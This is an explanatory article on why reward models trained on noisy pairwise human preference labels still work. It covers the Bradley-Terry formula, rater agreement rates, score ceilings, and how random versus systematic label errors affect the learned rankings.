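# Why noisy pairwise preference labels still train useful reward models

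## Preference labels, reward models and the kinds of label error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It is now one of several kinds of training that a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these records so that it can score any answer, including answers that no rater has seen. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

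Individual preference labels are unreliable, and two raters who judge the same pair of answers disagree on roughly three pairs in ten. Models trained on these labels still make better assistants. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, yet labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of that gain came from first training the model to imitate answers written by labellers, but training on the comparisons improved it further. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model fitted to human labels. Its score on Arena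 Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

### How raters produce a label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt one rater judged better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. To limit cost, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor.

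Those 36 comparisons give less information than 36 separate opinions, because a contractor who misreads the prompt can spoil all of them. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem when they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset as if they were unrelated, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all comparisons from one prompt together.

Wang and colleagues used a more expensive procedure. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair, discarded the pair if these differed by more than two steps, and otherwise averaged them. Their reward model was therefore trained on the combined judgement of several people, after filtering had removed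 some of the hardest pairs along with the careless ratings. The result shows that human labels work, but it is weaker evidence that raw labels from single raters do.

Whatever rating scale annotators use, developers usually reduce each rating to a binary label before training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the most common practice, with a response rated "slightly better" or "much better" labelled "chosen" and the other labelled "rejected".

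### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, r. To connect these numbers with labels, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that sports analysts use for ranking teams:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

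The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself.

Suppose the model scores A at 1.35 and B at 0.50. The reward gap is 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 0.70, so the model predicts that about 70 percent of raters will choose A. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 2 means 88 percent and a gap of 4 means 98 percent.

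Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the gap at 0.85, the loss is 0.36 for a label favouring A and 1.21 for a label favouring B. The gradient from each label is equal in size to the probability the model gave the opposite label, so a label for A widens the gap with a gradient of 0.30 and a label for B narrows it with a gradient of 0.70. If ten raters judge this pair, seven for A and three for B, the widening gradients total 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 and the narrowing gradients total 3 × 0.70 = 2.1, so the gap stays where it is. A remains ahead, and the three labels for B determine by how much. Without them, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit.

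Training sets rarely have ten raters per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots. There, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 labels. That is too few to estimate a separate score for every response. Reward modelling can still work because the model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every pair. If thousands of pairs compare an answer that follows the instruction with one that ignores it, their labels all bear on the same few features. The seven-to-three majority then appears across those pairs, even though each pair has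 only one label.

Once trained, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy, the language model being trained, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, to limit over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Scoring errors matter more here than on a fixed set of pairs, because training can push the policy towards responses the reward model overrates.

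### Why the formula already expects disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the probability of each label, so it treats the label as a random draw. Sun and colleagues set out assumptions about raters that lead to this formula. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that each rater adds a personal deviation to each response's value and picks the response with the larger total. A given rater's choice on a given pair is then determined, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. If the difference between the two deviations has the same logistic distribution for all pairs and is independent across draws, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If the distribution is normal instead, the result is a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

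On this account, when the reward gap is 0.85, three labels in ten favor the weaker response, even if no rater is careless. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a model of this type, and 33.6 percent of them differed from the labels a noiseless rater would have given. This figure depends on how widely the simulated rewards were spread, so it is not an estimate of human error. It does show that a third of the labels can be "wrong" even when the labels follow the formula perfectly.

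This sort of disagreement is also useful because it shows the size of the reward gap between two responses. A seven-to-three split implies a gap of 0.85, and a nineteen-to-one split implies a gap of 2.94. If raters always picked the better response, their labels would show which response in each pair was better but not by how much.

Real raters fit the assumptions only roughly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the other things that affect labels. The most important assumption is that personal deviations have the same distribution for every pair. If most raters slightly overrate whichever response is longer, their deviations are biased toward that response, and the formula includes this bias in its estimate of the response's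 true value.

### What a label can be wrong against

A label is an error only relative to some standard, and the literature uses at least three standards without always distinguishing them.

A label can be wrong relative to the rater's own considered view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of what looks like disagreement between people also exists within a single person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator rated the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model twice, scoring it 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. The paper notes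 that the more widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person twice, so this kind of error can't be measured in most data.

A label can also be judged against the majority of raters, so that it is wrong if most of the rater population would have chosen the other response. This standard suits the Bradley-Terry formula, in which A has the higher score exactly when more than half of raters prefer it. However, which labels count as wrong then depends on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia. And when the choice between two responses depends on values, the standard counts minority labels as wrong even though those raters made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

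Some prompts also have a known correct answer, as in arithmetic or in code that either passes its tests or fails them. The majority can prefer the wrong answer, and both responses may be false, since, as Lambert stresses, "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. In the programming data of Wang and colleagues, annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those labels alone picked the right solution in only 54.8 percent of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark that scores only correctness. The researchers suspect that this mismatch explains the score. If so, the annotators may have followed their instructions and still produced labels that were a poor guide to which program works.

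### Random, gap-dependent and systematic error

Random errors reverse labels independently of the pair's content and of other raters' errors, so they are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models raters who occasionally assign an arbitrary label out of fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention. An arbitrary choice between two options is right half the time, so if one label in five is arbitrary, the flip rate ε (the probability that a label is reversed from its reference) is 10 percent.

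Gap-dependent error is more likely when the two responses are close in quality. Raters will split almost evenly between two competent drafts of the same email, but not between a competent draft and a rude one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern, and the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show it. When participants had first called a response only "slightly better", their second judgement was so inconsistent with the first that the researchers kept only the "much better" pairs in their tests. An error on a close pair also does less harm, because a policy that learns to prefer the slightly worse email will write only slightly worse emails.

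Systematic error depends on some feature of the responses or is shared by many raters, so it repeatedly biases labels in the same direction. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that the model hedges partly because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers would then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

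Wang and colleagues measured how answer length affects a reward model's choices. A reward model fitted to their English and programming labels chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 84.6 percent of the time when both were concise. When they replaced the incorrect answer with a wordier incorrect one, the figure fell to 59.8 percent. A reward model built from the same language model but fitted to their multilingual labels fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent, which suggests that the difference came from the data. The English labels may still have been right. If longer answers really were better in most of those pairs, the reward model would have learned to favor length from accurate labels just as it would from biased ones.

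Whether an error counts as systematic also depends on the reference used to judge the labels. If nearly all raters favour confident prose, a label that prefers a confident but false answer agrees with the majority, but it is an error if the reference is factual accuracy. Comparing labels with the majority preference therefore cannot reveal a bias that most raters share. A claim that a reward model is "more accurate than its labels" can be checked only if the reference is named.

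The argument to test is that scattered label errors mostly cancel because a reward model learns from many comparisons through shared parameters. Scattered errors do not consistently favor one kind of response, so they push those parameters in conflicting directions. Across enough pairs, they shrink the reward gaps and slow learning but leave the better response ahead. Systematic errors push the parameters in the same direction every time. The loss treats them the same as real preferences, so the reward model learns them and the policy then exploits them. If this is right, the share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of damage by itself. The same number of errors should do much more harm when they are systematic, and collecting more labels from the same raters should reduce the effect of only the scattered errors.

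## What a 70 percent agreement rate says about the labels

When two raters disagree about a pair, one of them has departed from the majority preference. So 70 percent agreement means that a sizeable share of labels are wrong by that standard, but it does not determine how large that share is. Raters could reach 70 percent by erring equally often on every pair, or by agreeing completely on some pairs and splitting evenly on the rest. These two patterns imply different label accuracies, and a reward model's test score must be interpreted differently under each.

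### If every pair is equally hard

Take the majority of the whole rater population as the reference. Suppose that on every pair a rater picks the majority's choice with the same probability q, independently of other raters. Two raters give the same label if both match the majority, which has probability q², or if both miss it, which has probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate a is therefore

a = q² + (1 − q)²

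and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

At a = 0.70, the square root is 0.632 and q is 0.816. A single label matches the majority 81.6 percent of the time, so the flip rate is 18.4 percent, not 30 percent. The raters disagree on 30 percent of pairs, and one of the two labels is wrong in each, which adds 15 points to the flip rate. Both labels are wrong in another 3.4 percent of pairs, which adds the remaining 3.4 points.

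On these assumptions, a few extra raters are usually enough to recover the majority. A vote of three is right when at least two of them match the majority, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 91 percent. A vote of five is right 95 percent of the time. At 60 percent agreement, q falls to 72.4 percent, so a vote of three is right 81 percent of the time and a vote of five 87 percent.

### A mixture with the same agreement rate

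Now suppose that raters are unanimous on 40 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the other 60 percent. Two raters always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the others, so the agreement rate is again 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.

Label accuracy is now only 70 percent, and most pairs in this dataset have no majority preference to recover. When raters are equally likely to prefer either response, a label matches the reference half the time, whichever response is chosen as the reference. Adding raters doesn't help, because their majority vote is equally random. Errors on these evenly matched pairs do little harm in training, even though the labels look worse than in the equal-difficulty case.

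### The score ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs with one label each. Even a perfect model, which always picks the majority's choice, loses a point whenever the rater who labelled the pair was in the minority. The highest score a model can expect therefore equals the average label accuracy.

To see what agreement implies about the ceiling in general, let d be the majority's lead on a pair, the share of raters who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the other. An 82–18 split has a lead of 0.64. One rater matches the majority with probability (1 + d)/2, and two raters agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. Averaging over pairs gives

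agreement rate = (1 + mean of d²)/2

score ceiling = (1 + mean of d)/2

An agreement rate of 0.70 fixes the mean squared lead at 0.40 but leaves the mean lead open. Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the mean lead is at least 0.40. And because the square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the squares, the mean lead is at most √0.40, or 0.632. It follows that

a ≤ score ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

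At 70 percent agreement, the ceiling ranges from 70 percent in the mixture to 81.6 percent in the equal-difficulty case. If leads run evenly from 0 to 1, agreement is 66.7 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent, a little above the middle of the range for that agreement rate. The agreement rate between two raters cannot distinguish these cases. Adding a third rater does not help, because the pairwise rate also determines how often all three agree. At 70 percent pairwise agreement, three raters are unanimous on 55 percent of pairs in both the mixture and the equal-difficulty case. Telling the two apart takes at least four raters on the same pairs, or other information about how difficulty varies.

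The choice affects how to interpret a reward model's test score. Suppose a model scores 70 percent where raters also agree 70 percent of the time. If all pairs are equally hard and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', its population-level accuracy s satisfies 0.816s + 0.184(1 − s) = 0.70, so s is 81.6 percent, the same as one rater's accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a score of 80 percent would mean a population-level accuracy of 97 percent. In the mixture, a score of 70 percent means that the model is right on every pair that has a right answer.

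A 70 percent score can also match the model's population-level accuracy. If the coin-toss pairs were 51–49 splits instead, each would have a narrow majority. A model that orders all the unanimous pairs and half of the close ones correctly would then score 70 percent against single labels and also have a population-level accuracy of 70 percent. Its errors would be nearly harmless, but it would still get 30 percent of the pairs wrong.

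### Agreement on a wrong answer

The equation for q has a second solution, 0.184. This value is impossible if q is the share of raters who side with the majority, since that share can't be below half, but it is possible if q is the share who choose a known correct answer. If 82 percent of raters prefer a confident false answer, two raters still agree 70 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the labels are right.

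Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on this kind of accuracy but no lower limit. Raters who disagree cannot both be right, so labels with 70 percent agreement are at most 81.6 percent accurate. But raters who always agree can be wrong every time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Two crowdworkers who both make that choice count as agreeing.

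Higher agreement does not prove that labels are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened labellers who produced the training data. The unscreened labellers may have judged more carefully or relied on simpler criteria that are easier to agree on.

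### Who agreed with whom

Published agreement rates come from different comparisons, and some of them don't fit the formula above at all.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, gives unusually detailed agreement figures. Labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time across the training data. On summaries from one small model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time (the margins are standard errors). These comparisons exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises the rates. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest.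 When researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some of that rise must come from people noticing things they had missed, though people deferring to each other may also have contributed.

The figure of about 63 percent from Bai and colleagues is often quoted beside these, but it compares Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers. With two groups of different accuracy, q₁ and q₂, the equal-difficulty formula becomes

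(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) = 2a − 1

If both groups are equally accurate, each is right 75.5 percent of the time. If the researchers always match the reference, the crowdworkers are right only 63 percent of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case holds, or whether the researchers are in fact the less accurate group. The crowdworkers were a fairly unfiltered sample, since the researchers selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement.

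The agreement rate also depends on the question raters answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0 percent of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5 percent of the time about which was safer. When they had to give one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7 percent. Presumably some weighted safety more heavily than others, so a single label reflects both their judgement of the responses and their priorities.

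Raw agreement rates in more recent datasets aren't much higher. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used four labels per pair from native English speakers with university degrees. On average, each rater agreed with the others 67.0 percent of the time, ranging from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task. An automated judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reached 67.4 percent on the same measure.

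The agreement of 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset of Wang and colleagues, is a weighted Cohen's kappa, so it can't be compared directly with a 70 percent agreement rate. This statistic subtracts the agreement expected by chance and penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. It falls only a little when two annotators pick opposite responses as "slightly better", although their binary labels contradict each other. The researchers also computed it only on the three closest ratings that their filter kept, and such a filter raises agreement even among random ratings. If five raters toss coins, for example, at least three of them always get the same result. Careful recruitment may well have helped, as the researchers believe, but we can't tell from the kappa how much, and we can't use it in the formula for q.

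In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the dataset whose procedure they followed, annotators also had to choose one of the two responses. The researchers also excluded pairs with a near-zero average rating from reward-model training because such pairs might add noise.

### Reward models beside their ceilings

The table shows how accurately reward models predict single labels, along with the agreement rate for the same kind of pair. The ceilings follow from the inequality above and do not account for sampling error in the agreement rates. All figures are percentages.

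| Pairs and raters | Two raters agree | Score ceiling | Reward model matches one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 68.6 to 80.5 | 70.8 ± 1.8 |
| The same, from a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 70.8 to 82.2 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 60.4 to 72.8 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
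| The same researchers, news summaries | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 66.9 to 79.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, assistant responses | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 72.6 to 83.6 | 72.4 ± 0.4 |

In every row, the reward model matches a rater about as often as another rater does. Its accuracy also rises and falls with the agreement rate. On summaries from the policy trained with reinforcement learning, the reward model got 62.3 percent of pairs right, and people agreed on only 60.4 percent of them. Once a policy writes consistently good summaries, any two of them are hard to tell apart, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. A falling test score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has become worse.

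The last row slightly overstates how well the model predicts the preferences of labellers it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy on the unseen group was 69.6 percent, about three points lower, which suggests that the models had learned some habits of particular labellers as well as shared preferences. If all pairs are equally hard, 69.6 percent corresponds to a population-level accuracy of 79 percent, a little below a single labeller's 84 percent. If the pairs are a mixture of unanimous ones and coin tosses, it corresponds to ordering 93 percent of the unanimous pairs correctly.

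### Where the ceiling probably is

Data from Stiennon and colleagues help to decide between these readings. They compared individual labellers with ensembles, in which at least three other labellers voted on the same pair. In the pure mixture, a vote is no easier to match than a single label, so agreement on the pairs in the first row of the table would stay at 68.6 percent. If all the pairs were equally hard, a vote of three would be right about 90 percent of the time, and another labeller would match it about 74 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 74.4 ± 2.0 percent.

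That match is so exact partly by luck. Some ensembles had more than three members, which raises the equal-difficulty prediction, and a smooth spread of pairs from even splits to unanimity predicts about 72 percent for a vote of three, which is also within the error. But the pure mixture fits badly, and two other comparisons count against it. Researchers agreed with the ensembles 84.4 ± 3.3 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with one another. On training pairs with enough labels, replacing one labeller with the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, which could not have happened if all the disagreement came from coin tosses.

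Equal difficulty does not strictly hold either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs from the same summary dataset, each judged by 22 raters. The raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. Gooding and Mansoor picked these pairs to illustrate the extremes, but if every pair had the 82–18 split that equal difficulty implies, an 11–11 result would occur only about once in 1,600 pairs.

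Reward-model scores point to the same variation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data. They sorted a validation set by how far the models scored the human-preferred response above the other, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6 percent of the human labels where this margin was largest, 54.4 percent where it was near zero, and 16.4 percent where it was most negative. The middle group looks like near-ties, and the last group looks like labeling mistakes on pairs with a clear answer. On average, the ten models also scored the rejected response higher in about 25 percent of the pairs they had trained on. All ten learned from the same labels and could share their faults, and GPT-4 is not a sample of human raters, so these figures don't measure the labels' error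 rate.

Real pairs therefore seem to lie between the two extremes, with a recoverable majority on many of the pairs that raters dispute. For the pairs in the first row of the table, the ceiling is at most 80.5 percent. Its estimated minimum is 74.4 percent, the ensembles' score against single labellers, because a perfect predictor would score at least as well. The reward model scored 70.8 percent, so it probably had several points still to gain.

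Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8, which suggests that the reward model had not reached its ceiling. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that the accuracy of the reward models behind its chat models was also still rising after more than a million comparisons.

### Whether the model beats a single rater

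If scattered errors cancel in training, a reward model should match the majority more often than one rater does. The direct test is to compare both with an ensemble. On the pairs in the first row, the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the ensemble 72.5 ± 3.8 percent of the time, and a single labeller 74.4 ± 2.0 percent. On the other three sets of summaries, the reward model agreed with the ensemble more often than a single labeller did, by 5 to 9 points, but its standard errors there were 6 to 10 points. The 2020 data therefore support the claim that the reward model was about as reliable as one labeller, but don't establish that it was more reliable.

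Anthropic's results from 2022 are somewhat more favourable. On about 320 test pairs, the largest reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. The team also tested the model on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to have a clear better answer. It chose that answer 86 percent of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75 percent reported by another team. Those humans were not the crowdworkers who labelled the training data, so the result doesn't cleanly test whether a model can outperform its own labellers. Still, a reward model whose raters agreed poorly beat typical people on a reference that neither had produced.

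Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether the model's predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each response. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. This suggests that the gaps between their reward scores are about the right size, but not that their accuracy is close to the maximum the noisy labels allow. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't predict which response raters prefer.

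### What an average score conceals

An average agreement rate of 71 percent can hide large differences between kinds of comparison, as tests with a clearer right answer show. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped who did what to whom in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the original 97.2 percent of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people did (84.1 percent). But when the improved summary was also shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

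Meta broke the average down by how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. The figures are the percentages of labels that each reward model matched on the test set for its own task.

| Rater's judgement of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
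| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

The helpfulness model's overall accuracy was 63 percent, but it was right on four out of five pairs where the rater saw a large difference. *Llama 2* states that raters also agreed with each other more on these pairs, and that accuracy on them matters most for improving the chat model. On pairs where raters saw the least difference, the models scored near 55 percent. This could mean that the labels were close to random, or that the models missed subtle differences that most raters would have seen. Collecting several labels per pair would show which explanation is right. Because the same rater chose the better response and rated how much better it was, the top category probably contains fewer labeling mistakes than a random set of equally distinct pairs would.

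The score can depend as much on the test set as on the model. Meta's helpfulness model matched 63.2 percent of the labels on its own test set and 80.0 percent on a Stanford dataset of comparisons from online forums.

For the same reason, scores on recent benchmarks are not comparable with the older held-out accuracies. The best conventional reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks use responses that their builders labeled correct or incorrect, so disagreement among raters does not limit the score. The 72.4 percent for InstructGPT's reward model may be close to the best possible result on its test, whereas 73.7 percent on JudgeBench means the model picked the wrong answer in about a quarter of the pairs.

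### Training on agreed and disputed pairs

If disputed pairs carry little information, developers might do better training only on pairs that raters agree about. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the Reddit summary data. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from pairs that several people had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reproduced the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested the models on 1,267 other pairs.

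The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement learned slowly and finished clearly last, as expected if many of its labels were close to random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models only on pairs with a predicted reward gap near zero, and accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. But the best model, which also learned fastest, was trained on pairs with a spread of agreement rather than on those with the most.

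Expert ratings of other summaries suggest why. Gooding and Mansoor measured how closely each model's ranking of these summaries matched the experts', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For factual consistency with the source, the high-agreement model scored 0.75 and the spread model 0.35. For choosing the important content, the high-agreement model scored 0.51 and the spread model 0.74. When everyone agrees about a pair, the two summaries tend to differ in obvious ways, so a model trained only on such pairs learns little about finer distinctions.

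There are two reasons to be cautious about the spread set's advantage. The test pairs were a random sample, so they were more like the spread and random training sets than the two extreme ones, and each training set was small. Still, Stiennon and colleagues had reached a compatible result on the full dataset. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the raters with the poorest agreement did not help.

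## Theory of random errors: why the learned ranking keeps its order

Doubtful labels can be worth keeping because labels that are often wrong may still favour the better response more than half the time. If the errors are random, this is true of every pair, however close, and the proof takes two lines of algebra. But the proof treats each pair separately, and random errors can do more damage than it suggests when a reward model has to fit all the pairs at once with a single score per response.

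### How flips change a preference probability

Let η, the true preference probability for a pair, be the chance that a randomly chosen careful rater prefers response A to response B. Each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. Flips include only mistakes such as misclicks and misreadings, so a sincere preference for the less popular response does not count as one.

A recorded label can favour A because the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, which has probability η(1 − ε). It can also favour A because the rater preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − η)ε. Adding these gives

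observed probability = (1 − 2ε)η + ε

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, a response whose true probability of being preferred is p is labelled as preferred with probability ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). As long as ε is below ½, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the observed probability is on the same side of ½ as the true one. With ε at 0.2, a 70–30 split becomes 62–38, and a 51–49 split becomes 50.6–49.4. At ε = ½, each response is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, and above ½ the labels favour the wrong response. The formula is standard in classification theory, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies it to preference labels.

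If raters slip independently, their agreement rates imply that the rate of slips in human labels, ε, is well below one half. Slips multiply the majority's lead on every pair by 1 − 2ε, so the mean squared lead in the recorded labels cannot exceed (1 − 2ε)². At 70 percent agreement the mean squared lead is 0.40, so ε is at most 18.4 percent. At 60 percent agreement, ε is at most 27.6 percent. The actual rate is probably lower, because careful raters would still disagree about some pairs.

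### How much the gaps shrink

Random errors preserve the order of the ranking but change the size of the learned preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds of the probability p that one is preferred, log(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the log-odds that unlimited noisy labels would give for pairs with different true reward gaps.

| True reward gap | Observed at ε = 0.1 | Observed at ε = 0.2 | Observed at ε = 0.3 |
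|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their true size. Large gaps shrink much more, because a share ε of the labels favours the worse response even when careful raters are unanimous. The observed probability therefore never exceeds 1 − ε, and the log-odds never exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.3 this limit is 0.85, and a true gap of 4 comes within 0.04 of it. Comparing a response with a very poor one therefore gives almost no information about whether the better response is good or excellent.

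### Why no set of scores fits exactly

The flipped labels shrink the gaps unevenly, so the reward model can't fit them perfectly just by using smaller scores. For example, if A, B and C are responses to one prompt, with A better than B by 2, B better than C by 2, and ε = 0.2, the observed log-odds are 0.99 both for A against B and for B against C. Scores that match both put A ahead of C by 1.97, but the observed log-odds for A against C are only 1.32. The labels still favour the better response in each pair, but no Bradley-Terry scores match all three log-odds.

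Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training does in such a case. They measure the distance between an observed preference probability p and the model's prediction q by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they separate. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. With unlimited data and complete optimization, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed probabilities.

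If the three pairs among A, B and C are equally common, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by 0.79 and B ahead of C by 0.79. The model then predicts a 69 percent preference for A over B and for B over C, compared with 73 percent in the labels, and an 83 percent preference for A over C, compared with 79 percent in the labels. The two errors are equal in size because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins matches its observed number.

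That balance also guarantees that the ranking keeps its order when every pair appears equally often in the data and each response has its own score. The better of two responses has a higher observed chance of beating any given opponent, so it wins more often in total. The fitted scores rank responses by total wins, so the better response also gets the higher score.

The guarantee no longer holds when comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A by 0.2, but raters compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. The fitted scores can match all three observed log-odds exactly, which puts A ahead of C by 1.97 and D ahead of C by 1.33. The model therefore ranks A above D, and more labels of the same kind will not correct it. This happens because the flips compress D's single large lead over C more than the two moderate steps that make up A's lead.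 Direct comparisons between A and D would move the scores towards the right order. A reward model links responses through shared features, so it could similarly undervalue a quality that raters saw mainly in comparisons where one response was much better than the other.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two fixed sources, one of winners and one of losers. Flipped labels don't fit the formula because flips make the two responses dependent. When a typical loser appears as the chosen response, the label has probably flipped, so the rejected response is probably a typical winner.

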